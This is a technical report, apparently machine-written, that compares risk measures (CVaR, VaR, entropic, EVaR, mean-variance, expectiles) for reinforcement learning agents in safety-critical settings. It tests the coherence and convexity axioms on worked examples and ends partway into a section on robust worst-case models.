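# Which Risk Measure a Safety-Critical Learning Agent Should Optimize, and Why

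## What a risk measure does to an agent's choices

A risk measure is a function that turns a random cost into one number. Banks and insurers use such numbers to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Engineers use them to compare a machine's possible behaviors when the outcome depends partly on chance. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) gives stormwater networks, self-driving vehicles and cancer treatment as examples of systems where safety is a concern.

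Learning agents usually optimize average cost. This is a weakness in safety-critical systems, because a policy can have an excellent average and still end in disaster once in a hundred runs.

### How an agent learns from averages

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical reward after each action. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces one run, or episode, and the sum of the rewards along the run is its return.

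The same policy gives different returns on different runs because the environment is random, so the agent has to compare distributions of returns. It usually does this by comparing their means. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Means are preferred largely because they are convenient. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent can calculate a state's value from the next reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, without keeping track of the run so far.

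Returns with the same average can have very different spreads. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure reward of 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000. Both average 50, and most people take the sure 50, but an agent that maximizes expected return has no reason to prefer either.

Safe reinforcement learning tries to deal with harm directly by keeping a separate tally of safety violations in each episode and usually requiring the average tally to stay within a budget. Here too, the average can hide rare but severe harm. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a tally of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a tally of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, well within the paper's budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times that budget.

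Tetteh and Fleming then measured trained agents on simulated navigation tasks. On the one task that all five of their standard algorithms attempted, only CPO kept its mean cost within budget, at 19. The worst tenth of its episodes cost 139 on average, more than five times the budget. It also did little of the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the three best performers. Each figure averages only three training runs, but none of the nine pairings of algorithm and task that they tabulated kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget.

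### Costs, tail levels and two policies

Z denotes the random total cost of a policy, which the agent tries to minimize. The tail level α is the fraction of worst outcomes in question, so α = 5% refers to the worst 5% of outcomes.

Papers differ on whether they score returns or losses and on what α means. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) scores returns, where higher is better, and notes that much of the field scores losses. Setting Z equal to minus the return converts one into the other. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, use α for the confidence level, so their 95% is 5% in this report.

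Suppose an agent can choose between two policies for the same task. Policy A has a cost of 10 every time. Policy B has a cost of 0 with probability 0.97, 50 with probability 0.02 and 500 with probability 0.01. For a delivery drone, A could be flying the long way round an airfield and B cutting across it. Because A's cost is always 10, it scores 10 on every measure below, so the agent picks B whenever B scores less than 10.

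### Eight ways to score a random cost

The **expectation** E[Z] is the probability-weighted average of the costs. For B it is 0.02 × 50 + 0.01 × 500 = 6, so an agent that minimizes the expectation picks B.

The **worst case**, at the other extreme, is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability zero. B scores 500 on this measure, so the agent picks A. B would still score 500 if the probability of the disaster were one in a billion.

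**Mean-variance** adds a penalty for spread:

E[Z] + λ Var(Z)

Here Var(Z) is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the size of the penalty. B's variance is 0.02 × 50² + 0.01 × 500² − 6² = 2,514. With λ = 0.001, B scores 8.5 and the agent picks it; with λ = 0.01, B scores 31.1 and the agent picks A. At λ = 1, B would score 2,520, about five times the worst cost it can incur. Variance also penalizes a cost below the mean as heavily as one equally far above it. Wang and Chapman reject it for flood control for this reason, since water below the average level does less harm than water above it.

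**Value at risk** (VaR) is the smallest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

B costs more than zero in only 3% of runs, so its VaR at α = 5% is 0 and the agent picks B. It would still pick B if the disaster cost five million instead of 500. At α = 2%, B's VaR rises to 50 and the agent picks A.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst α of outcomes, or equivalently the average of the VaRs at all levels below α:

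CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

The worst 5% of B's outcomes consist of the 1% that cost 500, the 2% that cost 50, and another 2% that cost nothing. Their average is (5 + 1 + 0)/0.05 = 120, so the agent picks A. This average includes only some of the zero-cost outcomes because the 5% boundary falls among them. The common description of CVaR as the average cost beyond the VaR therefore gives the wrong value for B, either 200 if "beyond" means strictly above zero or 6 if it includes zero. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers distributions with such blocks of equal costs, which arise whenever a model rests on scenarios or a finite sample.

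An earlier article, Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made CVaR practical to optimize. In present notation its central formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + (1/α) E[max(Z − s, 0)] }

The number s is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds one unit to the first term and subtracts P(Z > s)/α units from the second, which lowers the total only while the chance of exceeding s is greater than α. The best threshold is therefore the VaR, and the minimum total is the CVaR, so one minimization yields both. For B at 5%, s = 0 gives 0 + 6/0.05 = 120, s = 50 gives 50 + 4.5/0.05 = 140, and s = −10 gives 310. The quantity inside the braces is an ordinary expectation, which an agent can estimate from sampled runs.

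The **entropic risk measure** works through the exponential function:

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)]

The entropic risk measure averages exp(θZ), where Z is the cost, then takes the logarithm and divides by θ. The exponential gives large costs extra weight, and a larger θ makes the agent more risk-averse. At θ = 0.001, the average for B is 1.0075 and its score is about 7.5, so the agent picks B. At θ = 0.01, the average for B is 2.487, of which the one-in-a-hundred disaster contributes 1.484. B's score rises to about 91, so the agent picks A.

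Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Howard and Matheson with the first study of such agents, in 1972, and show that for small θ the measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. For B, this approximation is reasonably accurate at θ = 0.001, where it gives 7.3, but very inaccurate at θ = 0.01, where it gives 18.6. Values of θ also cannot be compared directly between papers. Wang and Chapman write the same measure with a different sign and scale, so their θ = −0.02 is θ = 0.01 here.

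**Entropic value at risk** (EVaR) combines the exponential with a tail level. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* traces it to Ahmadi-Javid in 2012 and derives it from Chernoff's inequality, which for costs reads P(Z ≥ z) ≤ E[exp(θZ)] exp(−θz) for every positive θ. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a cost that Z reaches with probability at most α. Each θ yields such a bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

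EVaR_α(Z) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln( E[exp(θZ)] / α )

B's EVaR at 5% is about 384, with the minimum near θ = 0.0116, so the agent picks A. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) states that, in general, VaR is never above CVaR at the same level, and CVaR is never above EVaR. For B, these are 0, 120 and about 384, respectively. As α approaches zero, EVaR rises to the worst case.

An **expectile** is the number e at which weighted overshoot and undershoot balance:

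τ E[max(Z − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(e − Z, 0)]

With τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean. With τ = 0.95, overshoot weighs 19 times as much as undershoot, and B's expectile is 4.80/0.059, or about 81, so the agent picks A. Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987, and *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) turns them into a training objective for agents.

### Where the choice flips

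| Measure | Setting | Score of B | Agent picks | Agent picks A when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | none | 6 | B | never |
| Worst case | none | 500 | A | always |
| Mean-variance | λ = 0.001 | 8.5 | B | λ is above about 0.0016 |
| VaR | α = 5% | 0 | B | α is below 3% |
| CVaR | α = 5% | 120 | A | α is below 60% |
| Entropic | θ = 0.001 | 7.5 | B | θ is above about 0.0022 |
| EVaR | α = 5% | 384 | A | α is below about 99.7% |
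| Expectile | τ = 0.95 | 81 | A | τ is above about 0.63 |

The agent's choice depends as much on the parameter as on the measure. VaR leads to the same choice as the plain average at 5% and the same choice as the worst case at 2%. With the entropic measure, the choice switches somewhere between θ = 0.001 and θ = 0.01, and a designer can't tell from the formula which of those values is sensible. CVaR is less sensitive to its parameter in this example, since any tail level below 60% leads to A.

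A risk measure can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that minimizes EVaR at 5% would accept a guaranteed cost of 383 to avoid policy B, whose average cost is 6. If the agent faces the choice thousands of times and the costs add up, it should minimize the average cost, because a thousand runs of B cost about 6,000 and a thousand runs of A cost 10,000. The reason to use a risk measure is that some runs do damage that later good runs cannot repair.

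The effect also appears outside toy examples. Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner for a spacecraft that inspects satellites in low orbit. Abdin set the rewards so that risky inspections have a higher average reward but bring a heavy loss when they fail. When Abdin changed only the mean-variance weight, the planner chose a different kind of mission. The risk-averse versions had about half the variance in total return, a lower chance of a mission loss, and a lower average return.

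### Why not just change the reward?

A designer might prefer to keep minimizing the mean cost and assign a higher cost to disasters. This works for policy B, because raising the disaster's cost from 500 to 1,000 raises the policy's mean cost to 11, and an agent that minimizes mean cost then picks A.

A standard reward stops working when harm builds up over several steps. Suppose the harm of a run is the square of its total cost. A step that costs 5 then adds 25 units of harm if the run has cost nothing so far, and 75 if it has already cost 5. A standard reward depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot assign both penalties to the same step.

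Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If two such reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then the return of one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the return of the other. So no per-step reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utility functions of the total. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one history. There the designer can build the reward, but only with a detailed map of the environment. The designer can also add the running total to the state, but this makes the problem bigger.

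When a utility function is applied to the total cost of the run, its difference from a risk measure is partly just terminology. An agent that minimizes E[exp(θZ)] ranks policies exactly as the entropic risk measure does, because the logarithm preserves order. Economists call these preferences constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

CVaR has no such equivalent. Suppose policy X costs 100 with probability 10%, policy Y costs 150 with probability 5%, and both otherwise cost nothing. At α = 5% their CVaRs are 100 and 150, so the agent prefers X. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the run is cancelled at no cost. X then costs 100 with probability 5% and its CVaR is still 100, while Y costs 150 with probability 2.5% and its CVaR falls to 75. The agent now prefers Y. This reversal cannot happen with expected utility, because the coin flip halves the difference between the two policies'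 expected utilities without changing its sign. It happens with CVaR because of the threshold s in the minimization formula. With s fixed, the formula is an ordinary expected disutility, but computing CVaR requires minimizing over s separately for each distribution.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the score is for, and the example of A and B cannot settle it. Four questions can narrow the choice of risk measure. Which axioms should the score satisfy when costs are added or scaled up? How much should the far tail count? What happens when the agent reconsiders its plan halfway through a run? Can anyone check the score against what the agent went on to do?

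## The axioms of coherent and convex risk measures, tested on an agent

Most axioms for risk measures come from finance, where the measure gives the capital a supervisor requires before accepting a bank's uncertain position. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that this amount should have: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. A measure with all four is called coherent.

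Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, applied the idea to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner has deposited ρ(Z), where Z is the random cost of fuel, delays, wear and crashes. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one for the worst-case cost. Majumdar and Pavone insist that costs be in money so that people can tell whether a deposit is reasonable, which would be hard with the abstract penalties that control engineers often minimize. They propose six axioms, the four above plus comonotone additivity and law invariance.

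The agency is a teaching device, and in practice the robot computes ρ(Z) for each policy and picks the policy with the lowest value, so only the ranking matters. For example, E[exp(θZ)] breaks translation invariance and the entropic risk measure satisfies it, but both rank policies identically. An axiom therefore matters for an agent only if breaking it can lead to a bad choice.

One example recurs below: a machine that costs 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise.

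### Monotonicity

If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′)

Monotonicity means that if one bank position does at least as well as another in every outcome, it should not need more capital. An agent has an even plainer reason to want this property, because without it the agent may choose a policy that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

A mean-variance objective can lead a robot to choose a controller that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Majumdar and Pavone consider two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four cases, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a variance weight of λ = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so the robot picks the second. Its higher cost in the best case reduces the variance by more than it raises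 the mean.

A small λ does not remove the problem. With these costs, the robot chooses wrongly only when λ is above about 0.44, but variance grows with the square of the costs. If both controllers cost 500 times as much, λ = 0.001 is enough to cause the wrong choice. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't help either. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) notes that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation also fails monotonicity. With a multiple of one, the more costly controller scores 3.58 and the other scores 3.62, so the robot again picks the more costly one. An agent trained on either objective has an incentive to waste resources whenever things go well.

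Monotonicity is hardest to defend when people value predictability. Passengers may prefer a bus that always leaves at ten to one that sometimes leaves five minutes early, even though the early bus finishes its route sooner. But if early departures strand people, a designer who scores the early bus as better in those outcomes has left that harm out of Z. Once Z includes all the harm, there are few objections to the axiom.

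### Translation invariance

ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for every constant c

Translation invariance makes ρ a sum of money. An extra unit of cash lowers a bank's capital requirement by one unit, and if a robot's owner sets aside ρ(Z) to cover the cost Z, the remaining cost has zero risk. For an agent, the axiom removes unavoidable costs from every comparison. If reaching a work site costs 30 whichever job the robot does there, the 30 doesn't affect which job it picks.

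Mean-variance satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and doesn't change the variance. In their table of the axioms each measure satisfies, Majumdar and Pavone mistakenly list only law invariance for mean-variance.

Translation invariance also implies that a sure loss never changes the agent's appetite for risk, which is doubtful for an agent with limited reserves. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its remaining reserves would pay up to about 4.8 to eliminate the machine's risk when it has reserves of 300. After a sure loss of 190, it would pay up to about 10.1, because a failure would take nearly all of the remaining 110. A translation-invariant agent would pay the same amount in both cases.

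The certainty equivalent of a random cost is the sure cost that an expected-utility agent finds equally bad. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) recalls Bruno de Finetti's classical result that only the entropic risk measures, with the plain mean as their limiting case, are both certainty equivalents and translation invariant. A designer who wants both expected utility and translation invariance is therefore committed to constant absolute risk aversion.

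One defence of the axiom is that the designer can include ruin in the cost itself. If a drone crashes when its battery runs out, a sure drain on the battery raises the probability of a crash, so the new cost is no longer the old cost plus a constant and the axiom does not apply. Another defence is that people can predict an agent's choices without knowing its history if its attitude to risk stays the same however much it has gained or lost. In finance, *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) notes that some authors question the axiom when interest rates are uncertain or no risk-free asset exists.

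### Positive homogeneity

ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for every β ≥ 0

Positive homogeneity requires that doubling every cost exactly doubles the risk, just as a trader on a futures exchange who doubles the number of contracts doubles the required margin. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom for robots on the ground that scaling every cost merely changes the units. But the axiom also applies when the actual harm doubles, which their argument doesn't cover. Converting dollars into cents leaves the harm unchanged, and even the entropic measure, which violates the axiom, scales correctly under that conversion if the designer also divides θ by 100.

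The entropic measure violates it, as the machine shows when the cost of a failure changes:

| Cost of a failure | Mean | CVaR, α = 5% | Entropic, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 4 | 80 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 8 | 160 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 800 | 678 |

CVaR is 80% of the failure cost in every row. The entropic score is close to the mean when a failure costs 10, but more than two-thirds of the worst case when a failure costs 1,000. This sensitivity to scale can also reverse a choice. At θ = 0.001, an agent using the entropic score preferred policy B from the previous section, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, to policy A, which always costs 10. Multiplying every cost by ten changes the ranking in the same way as raising θ to 0.01, so the agent then prefers A.

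The main dispute about positive homogeneity is whether an agent should be this sensitive to the size of the stakes. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, argue that risk may grow faster than the position, for example because a very large holding is hard to sell. Föllmer and Weber object that, under positive homogeneity, an acceptable random cost stays acceptable at any size. A random cost Z is acceptable if ρ(Z) ≤ 0, which means it is no worse than doing nothing.

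Suppose a gamble loses 1 with probability 1% and gains 1 otherwise. Its CVaR at 5% is (0.01 − 0.04)/0.05 = −0.6, so the agent takes it. CVaR scales in proportion to the stake, so the agent also takes the gamble when the stake is a million. With the entropic measure at θ = 0.01, the agent accepts stakes up to about 460 and refuses larger ones.

How fast a convex measure grows with the stake depends on the tail of the cost. *Liquidity, Risk Measures, and Concentration of Measure* studies how ρ(βZ) changes with β and links the shape of that curve to the tail for several families of measures. For a normally distributed cost, the entropic score grows with the square of the stake. For an exponentially distributed cost with mean 10 and θ = 0.01, the score becomes infinite once the stake reaches ten times its original size.

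The best argument for positive homogeneity is practical. Rockafellar points out that it keeps the optimization problem unaffected when the costs are rescaled. Designers of learning agents often choose the scale of the reward for convenience, and with CVaR that choice does not change which policy is best. With the entropic measure, rescaling the reward without adjusting θ changes how cautious the agent is.

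The designer can also keep the axiom and put the disproportionate harm into Z. Rau-Bredow describes this approach for liquidity risk, where it means lowering the payoffs of large positions. This approach is harder for an agent whose harm builds up over many steps because, as the previous section explained, a standard per-step reward cannot penalize the total disproportionately unless the state includes the running total.

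### Subadditivity

ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

Artzner and colleagues summed up this axiom as "a merger does not create extra risk". Rau-Bredow, who rejects it for banks, gives the clearest case in its favor. A clearing house guarantees its members' trades and collects margin from them in case they default. If two members merge their portfolios, the gains of one can cover the losses of the other. In every outcome, the clearing house needs no more extra money from the merged portfolio than it would have needed from the two separately, so it has no reason to ask for more margin.

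VaR fails subadditivity. Two independent machines of the kind described above each fail with probability 4%, so at α = 5% each has a VaR of 0. At least one of them fails with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of their total loss is 100. CVaR satisfies the axiom in this example. Each machine has a CVaR of 80. For the pair, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 0.16% in which both fail and 4.84% in which only one does, so the CVaR is (0.32 + 4.84)/0.05 = 103.2, which is less than the sum of 160.

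The failure can push an agent toward the wrong design. Suppose the agent can instead use two machines that always break down together. Their total cost is 200 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise, so the VaR at 5% is 0. An agent that minimizes this VaR therefore prefers machines with a shared fault to independent ones. The CVaR is 160 for the machines with a shared fault and 103.2 for the independent ones, so an agent that minimizes CVaR chooses the independent machines.

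Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is convex, and therefore rewards diversification, when all the costs are jointly normal and α is at most 50%. It is not convex here because the cost is usually zero and occasionally large, which is typical of safety failures.

Subadditivity is also useful when an agent is made of parts. If two machines each have a CVaR of 80, an engineer can be certain that the pair's CVaR is at most 160, however their failures are related. Adding the machines' VaRs, which are both 0, would give a bound of 0, but the pair's VaR may well be 100.

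Rau-Bredow's objection is that a merger can spread losses that separate banks would contain. Bank A holds risky assets, and bank B has borrowed heavily from other banks. If they stay separate, a large loss ruins only A. If they merge, the same loss ruins the combined bank, which then cannot repay B's lenders, and some of them may fail too.

A similar thing happens when one controller runs both machines and any fault stops both. The total cost is then 200 with probability 7.84%, and its CVaR at 5% is 200, more than the 160 for separate machines. This is consistent with subadditivity, because joining the machines changes their costs, so the new total is not the sum of the old ones. An agent that minimizes CVaR would account for the danger if its model of Z included the shared controller. The bank example is harder to answer because the supervisor scores the banks' assets, while the extra harm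 falls on lenders whose losses are not part of Z. Rau-Bredow's case is therefore strongest as a warning about leaving other people's losses out of the cost.

Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues point out in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that lowering the capital requirement after a merger can increase the risk that the capital falls short. If both independent machines fail, separate deposits of 80 each leave 40 uncovered, while a joint deposit of 103.2 leaves 96.8 uncovered. If only one fails, the joint deposit covers the full loss, while separate deposits leave 20 uncovered. In this example, pooling reduces the expected uncovered amount from 1.6 to about 0.15 but makes the worst outcome worse. Dhaene and colleagues propose an extra condition to limit such shortfalls and find that VaR, at a suitable confidence level, meets it most efficiently.

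Pooling copies of a single agent may not reduce risk, because copies that share a flaw fail in the same situations. Subadditivity allows pooling to reduce risk but doesn't require it, so the CVaR of two identical copies is the full 160. A designer who tests the copies one at a time can find the 4% failure rate but not whether the failures coincide. If the designer assumes independence, they will compute a CVaR of 103.2 instead of 160.

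Two machines failing together may also be more than twice as bad as one failing. If one delivery robot breaks down, others can take over its round, but none can when the whole fleet stops. No subadditive measure can score two copies at more than twice the score of one, but the entropic measure can. At θ = 0.01, it scores two machines that fail together at 22.8, about 3.4 times the score of one. Two independent machines score 13.3, exactly twice the score of one. Föllmer and Weber state the general rule that entropic scores of independent losses add up.

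### Convexity, the weaker demand

ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z′) for every λ between 0 and 1

Convex risk measures preserve the principle that diversification should not increase risk, but they do not require risk to scale in proportion to the size of a position. Föllmer and Schied introduced them with three axioms, monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin independently proposed the same class in *Putting order in risk measures* (2002). Every coherent measure is convex, because positive homogeneity and subadditivity together imply convexity.

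Convexity concerns how a fixed amount of work is divided, unlike subadditivity, which compares two full-sized risks with their sum. Suppose an agent can give a job to one machine or split it equally between two independent machines, so that each failure causes a loss of 50. Splitting the job lowers the CVaR of the total loss from 80 to 51.6 and the entropic score at θ = 0.01 from 6.6 to 5.1. But it raises VaR at 5% from 0 to 50, so an agent that minimizes VaR would put the whole job on one machine.

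Convexity is a weaker assumption than it seems. Föllmer and Weber explain that a translation-invariant measure is already convex if a mixture is never riskier than the riskier of its two components. Subtracting ρ(Z) from Z and ρ(Z′) from Z′ gives both a risk of zero, so under this condition their mixture has a risk of at most zero. Adding the subtracted amounts back, in proportions λ and 1 − λ, gives the convexity formula.

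Banks can hold half of one portfolio and half of another, but many agents cannot mix their options. A car facing an obstacle can steer left or right at little cost, but averaging the two sends it straight into the obstacle. Convexity does not imply that the average is a good choice, because the axiom applies to a mixture of the two maneuvers' costs, and driving straight ahead has its own cost. Rockafellar shows that a coherent measure, with or without positive homogeneity, keeps an optimization problem convex if the cost is already a convex function of the decision. The steering cost is not convex, so a convex risk measure does not make the search any easier.

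### Law invariance

If Z and Z′ have the same probability distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′)

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate law invariance with two equally likely outcomes. One task costs 1 in the first outcome and 10 in the second, and another task reverses these costs. The agency asks for the same deposit for both. The axiom lets a bank estimate its risk from past losses without modeling what caused them. Likewise, a learning agent can estimate ρ(Z) using only the total costs from a sample of simulated runs.

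A drawback of law invariance is that it ignores when losses occur. Suppose a rescue robot can take either of two routes, each with a 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. Breakdowns happen on random days on one route, and on the other they happen in storms, when other robots are also failing and people most need help. If Z covers only this robot's repair bill, a law-invariant measure gives both routes the same score. The scores differ if Z covers the losses of the whole system, because the storm breakdowns coincide with other losses and so change the distribution of the total. Law invariance is therefore reasonable for the total harm but can mislead an agent that applies it to its own share.

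The axiom also makes the score depend on a single probability model. Coherence alone does not require this, because every coherent measure is a worst-case expected cost over some set of models.

### Comonotone additivity

If Z and Z′ rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

Two costs are comonotone if one never rises between two outcomes while the other falls. In symbols, (Z(ω) − Z(ω′))(Z′(ω) − Z′(ω′)) ≥ 0 for all outcomes ω and ω′. Such costs never offset each other, so a bank that holds both should get no credit for diversification. Under the axiom, a robot likewise gets no credit for a backup sensor that fails in the same fog as the main one.

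The argument against positive homogeneity also applies to comonotonic additivity. Any cost Z is comonotone with itself, so comonotonic additivity requires ρ(2Z) = 2ρ(Z). An engineer who thinks that two simultaneous failures are more than twice as bad as one must therefore reject both axioms. The entropic measure violates both, since it assigns 22.8 to two machines that fail together, while twice its value for one machine is 13.3.

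The following table shows which axioms each measure from the previous section satisfies. It omits law invariance because all of the measures have it.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex | Comonotone additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
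| Mean-variance | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Expectile, τ above 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Mixtures of CVaR

The expectation, the worst case and CVaR satisfy every axiom, and they belong to a single family. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that the coherent measures that are also law invariant and comonotone additive are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail levels, given a mild continuity condition:

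ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

Here ν assigns non-negative weights, which add up to one, to the tail levels from 0 to 1. Putting all the weight on α = 1 gives the expectation, and putting it all on α = 0 gives the worst case. Half the weight on α = 1 and half on α = 5% gives the single machine a score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 80 = 42. Without comonotone additivity the family is larger but still built from CVaR, since every law-invariant coherent measure is the highest score over some collection of such averages. Kusuoka also proved that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant coherent measure that never falls below VaR at the same level, so it adds the least caution for a designer who wants to replace VaR with such a measure.

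These averages are called distortion risk measures because the same score results from distorting probabilities. For a cost that is never negative, the formula is

ρ(Z) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(Z > z)) dz

The function g rises from 0 to 1 and is concave, so it inflates small probabilities. With g(p) = p, the formula gives the mean. CVaR at 5% uses g(p) = p/0.05, capped at 1. For one machine, the probability of exceeding any level below 100 is 0.04, which g turns into 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × 100 = 80. For two independent machines, the probability is 0.0784 for levels below 100 and 0.0016 for levels between 100 and 200. Applying g gives 1 and 0.032, so the score is 100 + 3.2 = 103.2. For VaR, g jumps from 0 to 1 just above p = 0.05, so it is not concave, and it turns the machine's 4% chance of failure into zero.

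Föllmer and Weber describe another member of the family that is easy to interpret. With g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the score is the expected cost of the worst of n independent runs, which is about 18.5 for one machine and n = 5. A designer who finds it hard to choose a tail level may find it easier to choose a number of runs.

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, gives a third description, under the name spectral risk measures:

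ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ VaR_p(Z) φ(p) dp

The weight φ(p) applies to the outcome at tail level p, with the worst outcomes near p = 0. Acerbi proved that the measure is coherent if and only if φ is non-negative, integrates to one and never increases with p, so that a worse outcome gets at least as much weight as a better one. CVaR at 5% gives a weight of 20 to the worst 5% of outcomes and zero to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on a single point and none on worse outcomes.

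Acerbi's condition shows why subadditivity matters even for an agent that never pools risks. In another example from Majumdar and Pavone, three outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One policy costs 1, 2 and 3 in these outcomes, and another costs 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At α = 30%, the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so an agent that minimizes VaR picks the policy with the ten-billion loss. Subadditivity rules out this mistake because it requires weights that never increase with p. Such weights give the worst fifth of outcomes at least a fifth of the total weight, so every measure that meets the condition scores the disastrous policy at two billion or more.

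The axioms do not determine which weights φ to use within the spectral family. Acerbi regards φ as an expression of the investor's own attitude to risk and thinks that financial arguments alone cannot single one out. *Spectral risk measures and the choice of risk aversion function* (2007) compares weights derived from two standard utility functions and finds that the exponential weights behave sensibly, while the power weights can have perverse properties. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) constructs a single number for how risk-averse each member of the family is, so a designer can at least compare two candidates.

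### Should robots use this family?

Majumdar and Pavone conclude that a robot's risk measure should satisfy all six axioms. They argue that few passengers would board a self-driving car if they were assured only that it does not crash on average, but that a car that must never crash could not drive at all. Distortion risk measures cover the range between the average and the worst case and satisfy the axioms. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and Pavone would apply such a measure again at each step. They suggest choosing the measure by learning how people weigh risks in the task at hand and giving the robot the same weights.

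Their case rests on the interpretation of the axioms and on small examples, with no experiment on a robot. It also has a technical gap, because they assume a finite set of outcomes, whereas Kusuoka's theorem assumes that no single outcome has positive probability. *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) points out that representations by CVaR need not exist on finite sets. For example, with two outcomes of probability 0.4 and 0.6, no two different costs can have the same distribution, so every score is law invariant. A score equal to the cost in the 0.6 outcome then satisfies all six axioms, although it ignores a 40% chance of disaster. No average of CVaRs could ignore it, because each CVaR is at least the mean. The gap closes if the model includes some continuous source of randomness, such as sensor noise.

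Majumdar and Pavone consider monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance arguably suitable for any robot, but they are less sure about the diversification axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, in low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for leaning away from the vertical and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot hold its torso upright in one run and direct its gaze in another, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. They ask whether to drop or replace the two axioms for such tasks.

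Dropping the two doubtful axioms would leave four, all of which VaR satisfies, so the robot could again choose the policy with the ten-billion loss. Adding convexity would exclude VaR, but convexity and positive homogeneity together imply subadditivity, one of the axioms just dropped. Replacing the two axioms with convexity therefore requires dropping positive homogeneity as well, which would let the robot use measures such as the entropic one, for which doubling the harm more than doubles the risk.

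## Risk as a worst case over models, and errors in the model or the reward

The choice between coherent and convex measures also settles which errors in its own model an agent guards against. Every coherent measure equals the largest expected cost over some set 𝒬 of probability models:

ρ(Z) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z]

A model Q is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. For a convex measure, the maximum runs over all models, but each pays a penalty, which is typically larger the further Q lies from the reference model P that the agent believes:

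ρ(Z) = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − penalty(Q) }

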